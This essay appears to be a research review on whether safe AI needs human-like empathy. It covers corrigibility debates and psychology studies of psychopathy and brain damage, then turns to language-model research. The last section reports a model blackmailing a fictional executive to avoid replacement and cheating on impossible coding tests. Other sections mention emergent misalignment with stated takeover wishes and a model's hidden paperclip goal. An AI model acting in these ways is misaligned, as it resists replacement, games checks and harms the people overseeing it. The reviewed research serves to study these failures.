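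It's also hard to decide how strong the reluctance should be. A big enough prize will outweigh it if it is too weak, but the system may become useless if it is unlimited. For example, an allocator with an absolute ban on lying might refuse to estimate any patient's survival because the estimate could turn out to be false. Carlsmith thinks developers will have to give such rules a large but finite weight. They would also have to stop a system that refuses to lie from building another system that lies for it.

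### Image classifiers and the search for loopholes

A mind that works differently from a human one can still be reliable, and Carlsmith's main example is image-recognition software. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that the software labels it a school bus, although any person would still see a gorilla. The software evidently does not recognise things the way people do, but it labels most ordinary photographs correctly, including many that differ from those in its training.

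Carlsmith thinks choosing actions that fit an instruction may be similar to choosing pictures that contain cats. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. People's ideas of honesty also differ, but if Bob and Sally agree in all everyday cases and Sally is trustworthy in an emergency, Bob may well be too. To show that this AI is dangerous, someone would have to show that the differences arise in situations it will face, and that they lead it to seize power. Carlsmith thinks the book does not show this.

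The comparison is weaker for a system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal, as someone in his audience pointed out. A filter that catches 9,999 of every 10,000 harmful plans may be good enough for a system that considers only a few plans. But a system that considers a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that get through, and if these achieve more than the harmless ones, it will pick one of them, even if it isn't trying to defeat the filter. The altered gorilla, unlike an ordinary photograph, is the result of a search for pictures that fool the software.

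Carlsmith called this "a great place to look" for problems. He hopes a system that uses honesty to reject actions is less dangerous than one that tries to be as honest as possible, since maximising a concept tends to lead to bizarre cases. He is probably right about the concept of honesty itself. But if the system also has a goal that dishonesty would serve, it will keep finding gaps in its idea of honesty as it searches for better plans. This is the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, which Byrnes also faces, and Carlsmith agrees that it remains for any AI that pursues long-term results.

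### Whether capable machines accept correction

Yudkowsky and Soares think corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, is unnatural for a capable mind. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, they imagine someone offering you a pill that would make you want to murder people. They argue that you would refuse it, and that a machine would resist new goals for the same reason. They say corrigibility requires an "injury" to a system's ability to steer towards its goals, and that this injury would be hard to maintain as the system became more capable.

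Raemon (2025) writes in *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important* that MIRI seriously tried to describe a corrigible mind in a toy environment, with help from people who thought it would be easy. Raemon also recalls, from memory, a passage in which MIRI attributed its pessimism to what it learned from this attempt. Carlsmith gives the failure little weight because he thinks researchers focused too narrowly on systems that maximise one fixed measure of how good the future is, a pattern that a refusal to lie does not fit.

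The murder pill thought experiment explains well why a system with fixed long-term goals would resist correction. It applies less to a system that just refuses to interfere with its own shutdown. But few developers want a system that only refuses to do things, because they also want it to get things done. Scientist AI would avoid the conflict between pursuing goals and accepting correction by having no goals.

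People also disagree about how far beyond familiar situations the refusals would have to hold. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost every choice is extreme for a superintelligence, because it has options that nobody has had before. They compare this to the food in a modern shop, almost all of which would be extreme by the standards of our distant ancestors.

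Carlsmith would try to avoid making a system more capable at the same time as giving it new opportunities to do harm. Developers would increase its abilities while it had no chance to escape, test it at that level, and only then give it more freedom. He compares this with testing a brain emulation for a difficult job, where nobody should wait for the day it starts work and then give it a drug that raises its intelligence and changes its personality.

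That is sensible if developers have time. Someone in his audience described a company that has just invented a new kind of AI, knows that China has stolen its previous model, and wants a million copies of the new one working within two months. Carlsmith agreed that safety methods developed for the old kind might fail. He was mostly assuming that future AI would resemble today's, and he hoped that systems about as reliable as current chatbots could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. He said this in 2025, before the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face made that level of reliability less reassuring.

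He concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation. He also says that if machines smarter than people had such motives, it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on them to turn down chances to seize power. He wants early systems to help people find an alternative before anyone has to take that risk.

A commenter gave a different reason to think human-like motives matter, similar to Byrnes's argument for pride. Developers usually train an AI to get results, so without something like pride in following rules, it may treat a rule as an obstacle to its real aims. If so, a dependable refusal to do harm may need something like a human motive. The commenter would instead make keeping people in control the system's main aim, so that no other goal competes with it. No one has shown that either approach works in a system more capable than people.

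### Extending human concepts to new cases

An AI that refuses to manipulate people has to know what counts as manipulation. A medical AI might advise a woman who is deciding whether to give her brother a kidney. It could predict that she would say yes if it first described his life on dialysis, and no if it first described the risks of surgery, even though everything it might tell her is true. A human doctor affects such decisions too, but can't foresee the effect of every sentence. The AI has to choose an order, and ordinary ideas about manipulation don't determine which order would be fair.

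Carlsmith's later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is about how AIs should reason in unfamiliar situations. Philosophers often test a principle against particular examples and revise one or the other when they conflict. Carlsmith thinks an AI will have to do something similar, and that people should want it to do so in a way they would endorse after careful thought. He calls this "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. Two people who start with the same ideas about cruelty might disagree about medical experiments on pigs, and there may be no fact that settles who is right. They may still care a great deal about how a powerful AI would extend those ideas.

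The machine cannot always ask, because the situation may be too complicated for anyone to understand or there may be no time. Asking can also influence the answer. If the adviser asks the woman which facts she wants to hear first, the wording of the question may sway her as much as the facts would.

Safe AI needs some human-likeness, but only in certain areas. Carlsmith says that nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone, copy itself out of its owner's control or lie about its motives. Many borderline questions also matter little. For example, it probably doesn't matter much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program counts as alive, because the features that make it borderline also make it less like the life people value. Most philosophical mistakes can be corrected later. An AI's concepts need to match human ones more closely when a case is both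 borderline and important, and mistakes may be permanent. An AI with a slightly inhuman idea of manipulation might behave well for years and then approve a way of influencing people that they would have rejected had they understood it.

Carlsmith asks here for human-like concepts and judgement, and a disposition to use them. He doesn't ask for a machine that fears death or wants status. The disposition is the harder part, because a superintelligence would know how people would extend their concepts to new cases but might not care, just as a con artist knows what manipulation is and manipulates people anyway. Sympathy could give it a reason to care, but so could a firm commitment to respect people's choices.

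Carlsmith would first build systems that reliably refuse obviously dangerous actions, then use them to help develop better judgement about difficult cases. He admits that manipulation does not fit this order well, because any advanced AI that helps with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers, so it will need a good enough concept of manipulation from the start. He substantially qualifies his first essay by saying that if this concept must be very human-like, strange motives are a serious problem after all.

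Carlsmith suggests training AI on good examples of people applying principles to new cases, having skilled people judge its reasoning, and using other AI systems to extend those judgements beyond what people can assess. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, partly because machines can plausibly imitate whatever lets people make progress in philosophy. But a commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that human judges would stay reliable once a superhuman system was working hard to satisfy them. If AI became better than people at most things while its philosophy was still poor, it might be too late to stop.

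The same commenter asked whose philosophy the machine should learn. People disagree deeply even within one tradition, so at least some of their methods must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone or try to reproduce the whole range of human disagreement, but the commenter found neither acceptable. The medical adviser example raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Some families would think it wrong to press a sister at all, while others would think it wrong to let her decide without hearing how her brother lives.

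## How far empathy restrains harm in people

Carlsmith thinks a firm commitment might restrain a machine as well as sympathy would. The USC group assumes that feelings are much of what keeps people from hurting one another. Researchers can test this by checking whether people who lost those feelings through brain damage, or who seem never to have had them, judge and behave worse than everyone else.

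### Hunches about cards

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is the best-known account of how feelings guide decisions. It holds that people learn bodily reactions from past gains and losses, and that these reactions warn them off a bad option before they can say what is wrong with it. He and his colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. Two offer large gains but lose the player $250 on average over ten cards, as *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* explains. The other two offer smaller gains but earn the player the same amount.

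Healthy players start to sweat slightly before they draw from a bad deck. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the front of the brain that helps produce emotions, did not develop this reaction. They did react after they won or lost, according to the review *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025).

*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* sets out the main criticisms of Damasio's hypothesis. Players may work out which decks pay, and the sweating may follow their choice instead of guiding it. Healthy players also vary widely. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* points out that many of them prefer one of the bad decks, which pays out on nine cards in ten and then takes everything back on the tenth. Defenders reply that other kinds of evidence support the hypothesis, and that Damasio never claimed that bodily signals replace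 reasoning.

Even if Damasio is right, the players in the task are protecting their own money. Good hunches about risk would help a swindler avoid getting caught but wouldn't make the swindler more honest. The task therefore supports the claim that feelings help people look after themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether feelings protect others.

### Moral judgement after brain damage

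Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested moral judgement more directly by giving 50 written scenarios to six people with vmPFC damage, twelve with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. Using interviews and relatives' reports, a psychologist had rated empathy and guilt as severely reduced in five of the six vmPFC patients and less severely reduced in the sixth. The six patients' general intelligence was largely intact.

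The three groups gave similar answers when a scenario involved no moral question, or when the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They differed when the harm was close and physical, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The healthy participants or those with damage elsewhere disagreed among themselves about thirteen of these scenarios. In those thirteen, the odds that a patient would say yes to the harmful act were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If healthy people said yes 40% of the time, for example, patients would say yes about 76% of the time.

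In the other eight scenarios, the harm had no such justification. For example, a participant might have to decide whether to abandon her baby because looking after it was a burden. Every patient refused to cause the harm in all eight scenarios.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew two ordinary rules, one against harming people and one in favour of helping as many as possible. When only the first rule mattered, knowing it was enough. When the rules conflicted, most people's horror at the act counted against it, but the patients felt little horror.

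Kahane and Shackel (2008) objected to calling these answers utilitarian, because the word implies that the patients were following a principle of maximising everyone's welfare. They argued that Koenigs and colleagues should have sorted the scenarios by content rather than by how strongly people reacted and how much they agreed. This objection affects the label more than the finding. Later studies found the same tendency in other patients with vmPFC damage and in people with a dementia that damages the frontal lobes, according to *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014). *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the reverse in people with damage to the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. These patients reacted more strongly than healthy people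 and approved of fewer sacrifices.

So emotion probably influences moral judgement in hard cases. But killing one person to save several is not obviously the worse choice, and someone who makes it may care about everyone involved. The eight easy scenarios are more relevant to the worry about cold reasoners, and in those the patients made the same judgements as everyone else. However, they were only answering questions and had nothing to gain from a wrong answer.

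The patients still had some emotions. In another experiment, people with the same kind of damage rejected unfair offers of money unusually often, apparently out of anger. Losing the gentler feelings while keeping the anger is a bad combination, and it resembles the machine with human-like drives that people fear more than it resembles an indifferent tool.

### Distress as a brake on violence

The psychologist James Blair proposed in the 1990s that seeing other people's distress restrains violence. Most children find it unpleasant to see someone frightened or in tears, so they learn to avoid acts that cause such distress. On this account, a child who will grow up to be a psychopath feels only weak discomfort and does not learn to avoid those acts.

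Psychopathic people show weaker bodily reactions to others' distress and are worse at recognising sad and frightened faces, according to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal...*. They do not seem to have trouble working out what others believe or intend when the task doesn't involve feelings. The popular idea that psychopaths read emotions perfectly is therefore exaggerated, although *Direct and indirect effects of interpersonal callousness on aggression through empathy* (2025) cites research in which some psychopaths read others fairly well and used this skill to manipulate them.

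Blair also argued that psychopaths fail to grasp what makes harmful acts wrong. Most people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They think hitting a waiter would be wrong even if the restaurant allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to dinner is wrong only because of local custom. In Blair's studies, adult psychopaths tended to treat both kinds of act as equally forbidden.

Prisoners who want to seem reformed may condemn every act they are asked about, including those that only breach a convention. To make this harder, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 offenders a list of acts and had them separate the moral wrongs from the breaches of convention. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the acts.

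Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, thinks this version made the task too easy. The offenders knew that exactly half of the acts belonged in each group, so a clever person could sort many of them correctly by noticing how other people use the words. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers. The part of the psychopathy score that covers shallow feelings did predict worse performance, as Blair would expect. Both sides are probably partly right. Psychopathic offenders can learn which acts other people call morally wrong, but some may have to learn it as a fact about other people.

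### Knowing right from wrong without caring

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, gave 21 of the moral dilemmas used with brain-damaged patients to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. All three groups were more willing to accept indirect harm than close physical harm. The groups' judgements did not differ significantly (P = 0.81), although a stressful test had raised stress hormones in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. The researchers concluded that people don't need normal social emotions to judge such cases, and that emotions matter mainly for acting on the judgement.

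The sample is too small to support the first half of that conclusion firmly. On four of the eleven dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths approved more often by 20 to 40 percentage points. In a group of 14, that is three to six men, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The second half goes beyond what Cima and colleagues measured, because they tested only what the men would say and inferred from the men's crimes that they did not care.

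A larger study by Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, comes closer to measuring care. Among 222 male offenders, those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but no less to loyalty, authority or purity. This suggests that they care less about particular moral concerns, not that they are indifferent to rules in general.

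Other results conflict on whether psychopathic traits change what people say they would do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) reports that they do, but that they don't change what people call acceptable. Cima and colleagues also asked participants what they would do, and found no difference. A plausible explanation, offered in *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021), is that the components of psychopathy pull moral decisions in opposite directions, so a total score can hide their effects, since a callous person and a merely reckless one may get the same total.

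The dilemmas may also be the wrong test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that they test abstract principles, which people can apply by reasoning about words, rather than sensitivity to a victim's distress, which psychopaths are expected to lack. In that research, members of the public with high psychopathy scores reported having threatened people, bullied them and used force to get money, despite whatever they knew about right and wrong.

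### Empathy on request

Some psychopathic people may be able to empathize with others but rarely do it unprompted. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched videos of hands touching or hurting each other. Later, the researchers did similar things to the participants' own hands. When most people watch someone's hand being hurt, they use some of the same brain regions as when their own hand hurts. The offenders showed less of this overlap when they simply watched. When the researchers told them to empathize with the people in the videos, the difference between the groups shrank considerably.

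*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) notes that most earlier experiments had only asked psychopaths to look at pictures. Weak reactions in those experiments don't show whether psychopaths are able to respond more strongly.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (2021) calls Meffert's interpretation somewhat speculative because it relies entirely on brain activity. A man might activate the relevant regions by concentrating on how a slap feels, without minding that someone else is being slapped. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) reached a less hopeful result, stated in their paper's title: "imagining another in pain does not evoke empathy". Even if Meffert is right, the capacity for empathy is not much of a safeguard, because nobody prompts an offender to use it during a crime.

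Researchers often describe autism as nearly the reverse of psychopathy. Many autistic people find it hard to work out what someone else is thinking, but they care when they learn that the person is hurt. Blair drew this contrast in a 2008 paper. Because difficulty reading minds does not make people callous, this contrast suggests that the dangerous deficit is a lack of concern rather than a lack of cognitive empathy.

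The brain evidence is less clear. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss data suggesting that autistic people, too, can respond fairly normally to others' experiences when told to do so and less normally when not. Two groups that treat other people very differently may therefore show similar patterns of brain activity. If so, activity in these shared regions can't be what keeps most people from hurting others, or at least can't be enough on its own.

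### Empathy and everyday aggression

Psychopaths make up about 1% of the population, and research on them may not apply to everybody else. If empathy generally restrains people, less empathetic people should be more aggressive. In *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014) combined 106 results from studies of students, offenders and other adults, and called the relationship between empathy and aggression "surprisingly weak".

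Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. *Emotion Regulation and Aggression* (2025) gives a formula that makes them easier to picture. For a correlation of size r, the chance that the less empathic of two randomly chosen people is also the more aggressive one is

0.5 + arcsin(r)/π.

If empathy had nothing to do with aggression, the chance would be 50%.

| Type of aggression | Correlation with empathy | Variation in aggression that empathy accounts for | Chance that the less empathic person is the more aggressive |
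|---|---|---|---|
| All types | −0.11 | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| Verbal | −0.20 | 4.0% | 56.4% |
| Physical | −0.12 | 1.4% | 53.8% |
| Sexual | −0.09 | 0.8% | 52.9% |

Knowing that one stranger has less empathy than another would thus hardly help anyone guess which of them gets into fights.

The studies may have measured empathy badly. Vachon and colleagues acknowledge that most used one of a few questionnaires. People may describe themselves in these as they would like to be. Women score much higher than men on such questionnaires, but the difference shrinks or disappears in tests of behaviour and brain activity, according to *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* (2021).

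Poor measurement weakens correlations. If random error makes up half the variation in both the empathy scores and the aggression scores, the true correlation is twice the observed one. Doubling −0.11 gives −0.22, which still accounts for only about 5% of the variation in aggression. The questionnaires would have to be far less accurate than that, or systematically wrong, for the true effect to be strong. *Is There Really a Relationship Between Empathy and Aggression?* used physical measures instead of questionnaires, recording facial muscle activity, sweating and heart rate in 30 aggressive people and 30 others while they looked at pictures of social scenes. None of these measures differed significantly between the groups, though a study of sixty people could miss a modest effect.

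Another reply is that the questionnaires measured too narrow a range. Vachon built a new one in *Development and validation of the affective and cognitive measure of empathy (ACME)* because the old scales ran only from indifference to empathy and had no questions about enjoying others' suffering. On the new scale, scores for such enjoyment had moderate to strong links with aggression. Part of this link may reflect overlap between the measures, since admitting to enjoying cruelty is close to admitting to being cruel. Still, the result fits the distinction between an indifferent machine and one with hostile drives, because indifference seems to be less dangerous than hostility in people too.

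The average also hides differences between kinds of aggression. In *Distinct profiles of reactive and proactive aggression in adolescents* (2017), teenagers with less empathy reported more planned aggression, meant to get them something, but low empathy had no significant link with lashing out when provoked. The worry about AI mostly concerns planned harm, so the weak overall correlation somewhat understates how relevant empathy is.

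Weak correlations also don't prove that an extreme lack of empathy is harmless. Suppose 1% of people had almost no empathy and were ten times as violent as the rest. Each would be very dangerous, but together they would commit only about 9% of the violence, and empathy scores would be little help in predicting who committed the rest. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (2021) reports that psychopathic offenders are more than twice as likely as other offenders to reoffend, which suggests that an extreme lack of empathy is dangerous. But the standard checklist for psychopathy gives points for criminal history and impulsiveness as well as callousness, so it was bound to predict crime to some extent, and callousness can't explain the whole difference.

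### Unfair kindness

Empathy can also cause harm. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment and let them move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. Participants who had imagined how she felt were much more likely to move her up than those who had tried to stay objective. A transplant committee that had just met one patient's family might similarly favor that patient over others with a stronger claim to the organ.

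In another experiment, described by PsyPost, empathy led people to hurt a stranger. Participants decided how much hot sauce a contestant who had done nothing to them would get. Those whom the researchers had led to feel empathy for that contestant's opponent assigned more, but only if the opponent was in distress.

The psychologist Paul Bloom used findings like these to make a general case against empathy in his 2016 book *Against Empathy*. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person at a time, usually someone nearby or familiar, and doesn't grow stronger when there are a thousand victims instead of one. He recommends compassion guided by reason, which means wanting people to be well without taking on their pain. A doctor who felt every patient's fear, for example, would soon be unable to help them.

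Bloom's distinction has some support. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes research in which sharing others' feelings was not linked to less aggression or more kindness once the researchers controlled for other kinds of empathy. But Bloom may be too generous to compassion, which also favors some people over others. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* (2023) combined four studies of empathic concern, which is close to what Bloom calls compassion, and found that people felt more of it for members of their own political side. The difference was large (r = 0.44). Batson likewise used "empathy" mainly to mean concern for another person's welfare. So reason has to correct both feelings, and replacing shared feeling with compassion would not have kept the girl in her place on the list.

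Bloom disputes which feeling should restrain people, but his argument is also largely compatible with the USC group's premise, because compassion is itself a feeling that can restrain them.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?* (2011) that people can judge an act wrong, and avoid it, without empathy. Someone can disapprove of tax evasion without picturing a victim. In his view, moral judgment and restraint come mainly from anger at wrongdoers and guilt about one's own conduct, and parents can teach children both. He adds that psychopaths are a poor test of empathy's importance because their other emotions are shallow too.

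That last point seems right, and it also applies to Koenigs and colleagues' patients, who had lost guilt and embarrassment along with empathy. A defender of empathy can answer that children may first learn guilt by seeing the distress they have caused. If so, adults might manage without empathy only because they once had it. Cima and colleagues' psychopaths are also a problem for Prinz. If they really do judge normally even though all their emotions are shallow, moral judgement may not need guilt or anger any more than it needs empathy.

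### Guilt, fear, habit and principle

Feelings probably help restrain people, but sharing another person's distress looks like one safeguard among several, and perhaps not the main one in adults. Ranking the others is hard because people who lack empathy usually lack something else as well. The psychopaths Cima and colleagues studied had little reaction to stress, and psychopaths in general have trouble inhibiting impulses. A psychopath might commit a robbery because he feels nothing for the victim, because prison doesn't frighten him, or because he can't stop himself. Comparing him with an ordinary person can't separate these three causes.

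Self-control may well restrain harm, since much violence comes from anger. In *Normative Beliefs and Aggression* (2023), anger correlated at about 0.7 with both planned and provoked physical aggression, while the correlations for empathy were −0.25 and −0.19. The anger correlations are probably inflated, because people who report frequent rages will tend to report frequent fights. The same study found that people with more empathy reported slightly more planned attacks on others' friendships and reputations, possibly because understanding people helps someone find out what will hurt them.

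Principles can evidently guide judgement when feeling is weak, as they seem to have done for the brain-damaged patients who refused to abandon a baby. Whether principles alone also guide conduct is much less certain. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* explains that many courts draw a similar distinction, asking whether a defendant could appreciate that an act was wrong, which requires more than knowing that it was forbidden. Psychopaths can often recite the rule, but that alone does not show that they appreciate why breaking it is wrong.

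Outside pressure can make up for some of what psychopathic people lack. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* reports that long, intensive treatment can reduce their reoffending for considerable periods, even though their brains process moral questions differently. Those treated may have learned to expect consequences, formed better habits or come to care more. We would need to know which of these happened to tell whether people can be safe without sympathy.

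People whose frontal lobes are damaged before the age of 16 can become severely antisocial, and attempts to correct them repeatedly fail, according to *The neurobiology of moral sense* (2013). The patients of Koenigs and colleagues, all injured as adults, still knew what other people consider wrong. Perhaps feelings matter most while a person is learning not to hurt others, and knowledge and habit can partly restrain them afterwards. This would fit Blair's account and would also explain why empathy predicts so little about adults. But very few people have had such early injuries, and they are also insensitive to the future consequences of what they do, so they may have failed to learn from punishment rather than from other people's distress.

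## What present language models take over from people

A language model has no childhood in which to learn not to hurt others. It could pick up human restraint, human failings, or some of each from what people have written.

### Bias in moral advice

Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to give machines omission bias, the human tendency to prefer inaction, but language models already seem to have it, and more strongly than people do. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 written dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to a range of models. The models either advised someone or answered as a person would. An early version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which date from 2023 and 2024.

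In dilemmas that set a person's own interest against the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the participants did. This is weak evidence of generosity, since a model has no money or time to give up. When a moral rule conflicted with the best overall result, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people did.

In a second study, with almost 500 people, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. They also found that every model except GPT-4o leaned towards answering "no" whatever the question, a bias that people do not share. Suppose a nurse has seen a colleague stealing painkillers and asks a chatbot either "Should I report him?" or "Should I keep quiet?" An adviser with only an omission bias would tend to answer no to the first question and yes to the second, which may be bad advice but is consistent. If a model with both biases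 favoured reporting in 20% of its answers to the first question and 50% of its answers to the second, the average of 35% would reflect its reluctance to act, and the 30-point gap would come from the wording alone.

Imitation doesn't easily explain the second bias, because people don't have it. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. Perhaps raters mark a chatbot down more for recommending something harmful than for failing to recommend something useful. If so, developers accidentally strengthened a mild human bias.

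These models are all at least two years old, and current ones may have weaker or different biases. Cheung's co-author Maximilian Maier warned PsyPost that models are good at giving answers that seem compelling, so a nurse might not notice that the wording of her question had determined the answer.

### The assistant as a character

Models also pick up traits that nobody trained them to have. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

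Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, collect such cases and offer an explanation. All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They think a network learns to simulate many characters when it learns to predict text. In one of their examples, Claude's underlying text predictor was given a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. It continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. Later training picks out one character, the helpful assistant, and refines it. On this view, someone who uses a chatbot is talking to a character in a story that the network generates.

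The character a language model plays can draw on fictional machines as well as people. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued by writing that the goal was making paperclips. Nothing in its training would plausibly reward wanting paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

The theory also explains emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write code with hidden security holes then said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Crable reports that a couple of wrong answers to trivia questions, such as Paris for the capital of Germany, had a similar effect. According to Marks and colleagues, training on an answer makes the assistant more like a character who would give it.

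Made-up numbers show how little this might take. Suppose a network starts out 95% confident that the assistant is careful and 5% confident that it is malicious. A careful programmer leaves a security hole in 2% of programs and a malicious one in 50%. After one faulty program,

P(malicious | faulty program) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.57,

and after a second it is 0.97. But if the user had asked for faulty code, perhaps to teach a class about security, a careful programmer would have written it too, and the probability would stay near 5%. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training examples does prevent the wider misbehaviour, although the code is the same. This is good evidence for the theory, because a network that merely absorbed bad habits from the code should have absorbed them either way.

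Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. The network might have aims of its own and play the assistant only because that serves them, or it might be more like a neutral stage on which the character acts. They also wonder how this will change. If training on results comes to outweigh learning from text, as Byrnes expects, knowing what a person like the assistant would do may become a worse guide to the model's behaviour.

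### Dark traits from a short questionnaire

A network that has learned many characters will have learned some callous ones. Lulla, the USC doctoral student who compares AI with sociopaths, has tested how easily a developer could bring one out. *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) studies three traits that often occur together in people: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

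Lulla and colleagues first gave questionnaires and games to 318 people. Those who said they enjoyed others' suffering, and those with less sympathy, tended to score higher on the three dark traits. The researchers call this enjoyment the most central link between the traits, although lack of sympathy scored higher in their own analysis of how the measures connect (1.21 against 1.00). People with darker traits were not worse at reading others.

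They then trained seven models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to fill in personality questionnaires as a person with extreme traits would. The Machiavellian training used only 36 questions. The table gives the models' average scores on questions that were not used in training. Empathy scores run from 1 to 5, and a low score in the second row means more enjoyment of others' suffering.

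| | Before training | Machiavellian | Psychopathic | Narcissistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding what others feel | 3.62 | 3.63 | 3.84 | 4.16 |
| Not enjoying others' suffering | 4.64 | 2.39 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Approval of harm that no greater good justifies | 22% | 54% | 50% | 40% |
| Approval of harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Selfish lies told, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.62 |

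The training gave the models the profile the USC group fears, with cognitive empathy intact and concern for others much reduced. Before it, they described themselves as highly sympathetic but only moderately good at understanding people, which is roughly the reverse of a psychopath's profile. Those answers aren't evidence of real sympathy, and the models still chose about a third of the selfish lies available to them. But the answers do count against Crable's suggestion that AI agents are sociopathic by nature. The experiment better supports the worry that training can easily replace a decent character.

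It also shows less about human personality than Lulla and colleagues claim. All the dark models scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait they had learned, so they look more like one generally villainous character than three distinct personality types. The comparison is especially weak for narcissism, because the human study found no reliable pattern for the language models to match. The researchers' statistical model predicted people's narcissism slightly worse than giving everyone the average score would have.

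The tests were also narrow. A model that has learned to answer one questionnaire like a villain may answer the next one in the same style, and the tests of dilemmas and lying also used multiple-choice questions in text. The trained models had become poor at following ordinary instructions, according to Lulla and colleagues, so nobody could have used them to carry out a fraud that required planning.

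### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Questionnaires show only what a model writes, but researchers with access to a network can also look for a concept inside it and change how strongly it is active. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model made by their own company, Anthropic:

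1. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion.
2. They ran the stories through the network and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each piece of a word.
3. They averaged the activity over all the stories about one emotion, such as desperation, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text.

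The result is an "emotion vector", the pattern of activity particular to desperation. The researchers could then strengthen or weaken the concept while Claude worked on something else:

new activity = old activity + s × typical size of the activity × emotion vector,

with the vector scaled to length 1. When s is 0.05, this pushes the activity towards the emotion by 5% of its usual size. A negative s pushes it away.

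The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote cheerfully that he had just taken some Tylenol, that all his pain was gone, and that he wanted more. The "terrified" vector was much more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the rest of the message was the same.

They also affect what Claude chooses. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rate each activity, the way chess players are rated from their games. Strengthening "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. With that increase, Claude would choose the activity about 77% of the time over one that had been rated equally.

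Most importantly for safety, the vectors changed how often Claude misbehaved. In one test, it played an email assistant at an invented company and learned that a new system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write a program that added up a list of numbers faster than was possible. It could admit that the task was impossible, or cheat with a shortcut that worked only on the kind of list used in the tests. The table shows how often it blackmailed the executive or cheated, with each push at a strength of 0.05.

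| | No push | More desperate | Less desperate | More calm | Less calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on the program | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with a strong push away from desperation to about 70% with a strong push towards it.

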